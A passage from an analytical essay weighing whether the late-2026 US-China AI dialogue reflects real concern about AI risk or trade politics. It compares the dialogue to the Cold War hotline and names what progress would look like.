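The talks with China may also have had motives other than concern about AI. The first session took place inside trade negotiations, under a treasury secretary who was also trying to settle tariffs, farm exports and a trade truce that runs out on 10 January 2027. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen, a consultant, who expected both sides to choose easy subjects first so that they could show results, and who counted AI among the hard ones. Agreeing only to talk about AI is still easy, so it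 could have given both sides a result to show.

A government that intended to win the race would also want an incident channel, if only to avoid an accidental war. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States went on building missiles.

It is too early to say that the steps of late 2026 have failed. The accord and the dialogue are about ten weeks old, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took years. These steps have so far produced communication and promises of oversight, which rivals can accept without giving up the race. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. A definition of an incident, or a date for the next session, would show that the dialogue itself is working. To show that knowing the danger had changed their behavior, one of the rivals would have to postpone a training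 run that it wanted to start and could afford.
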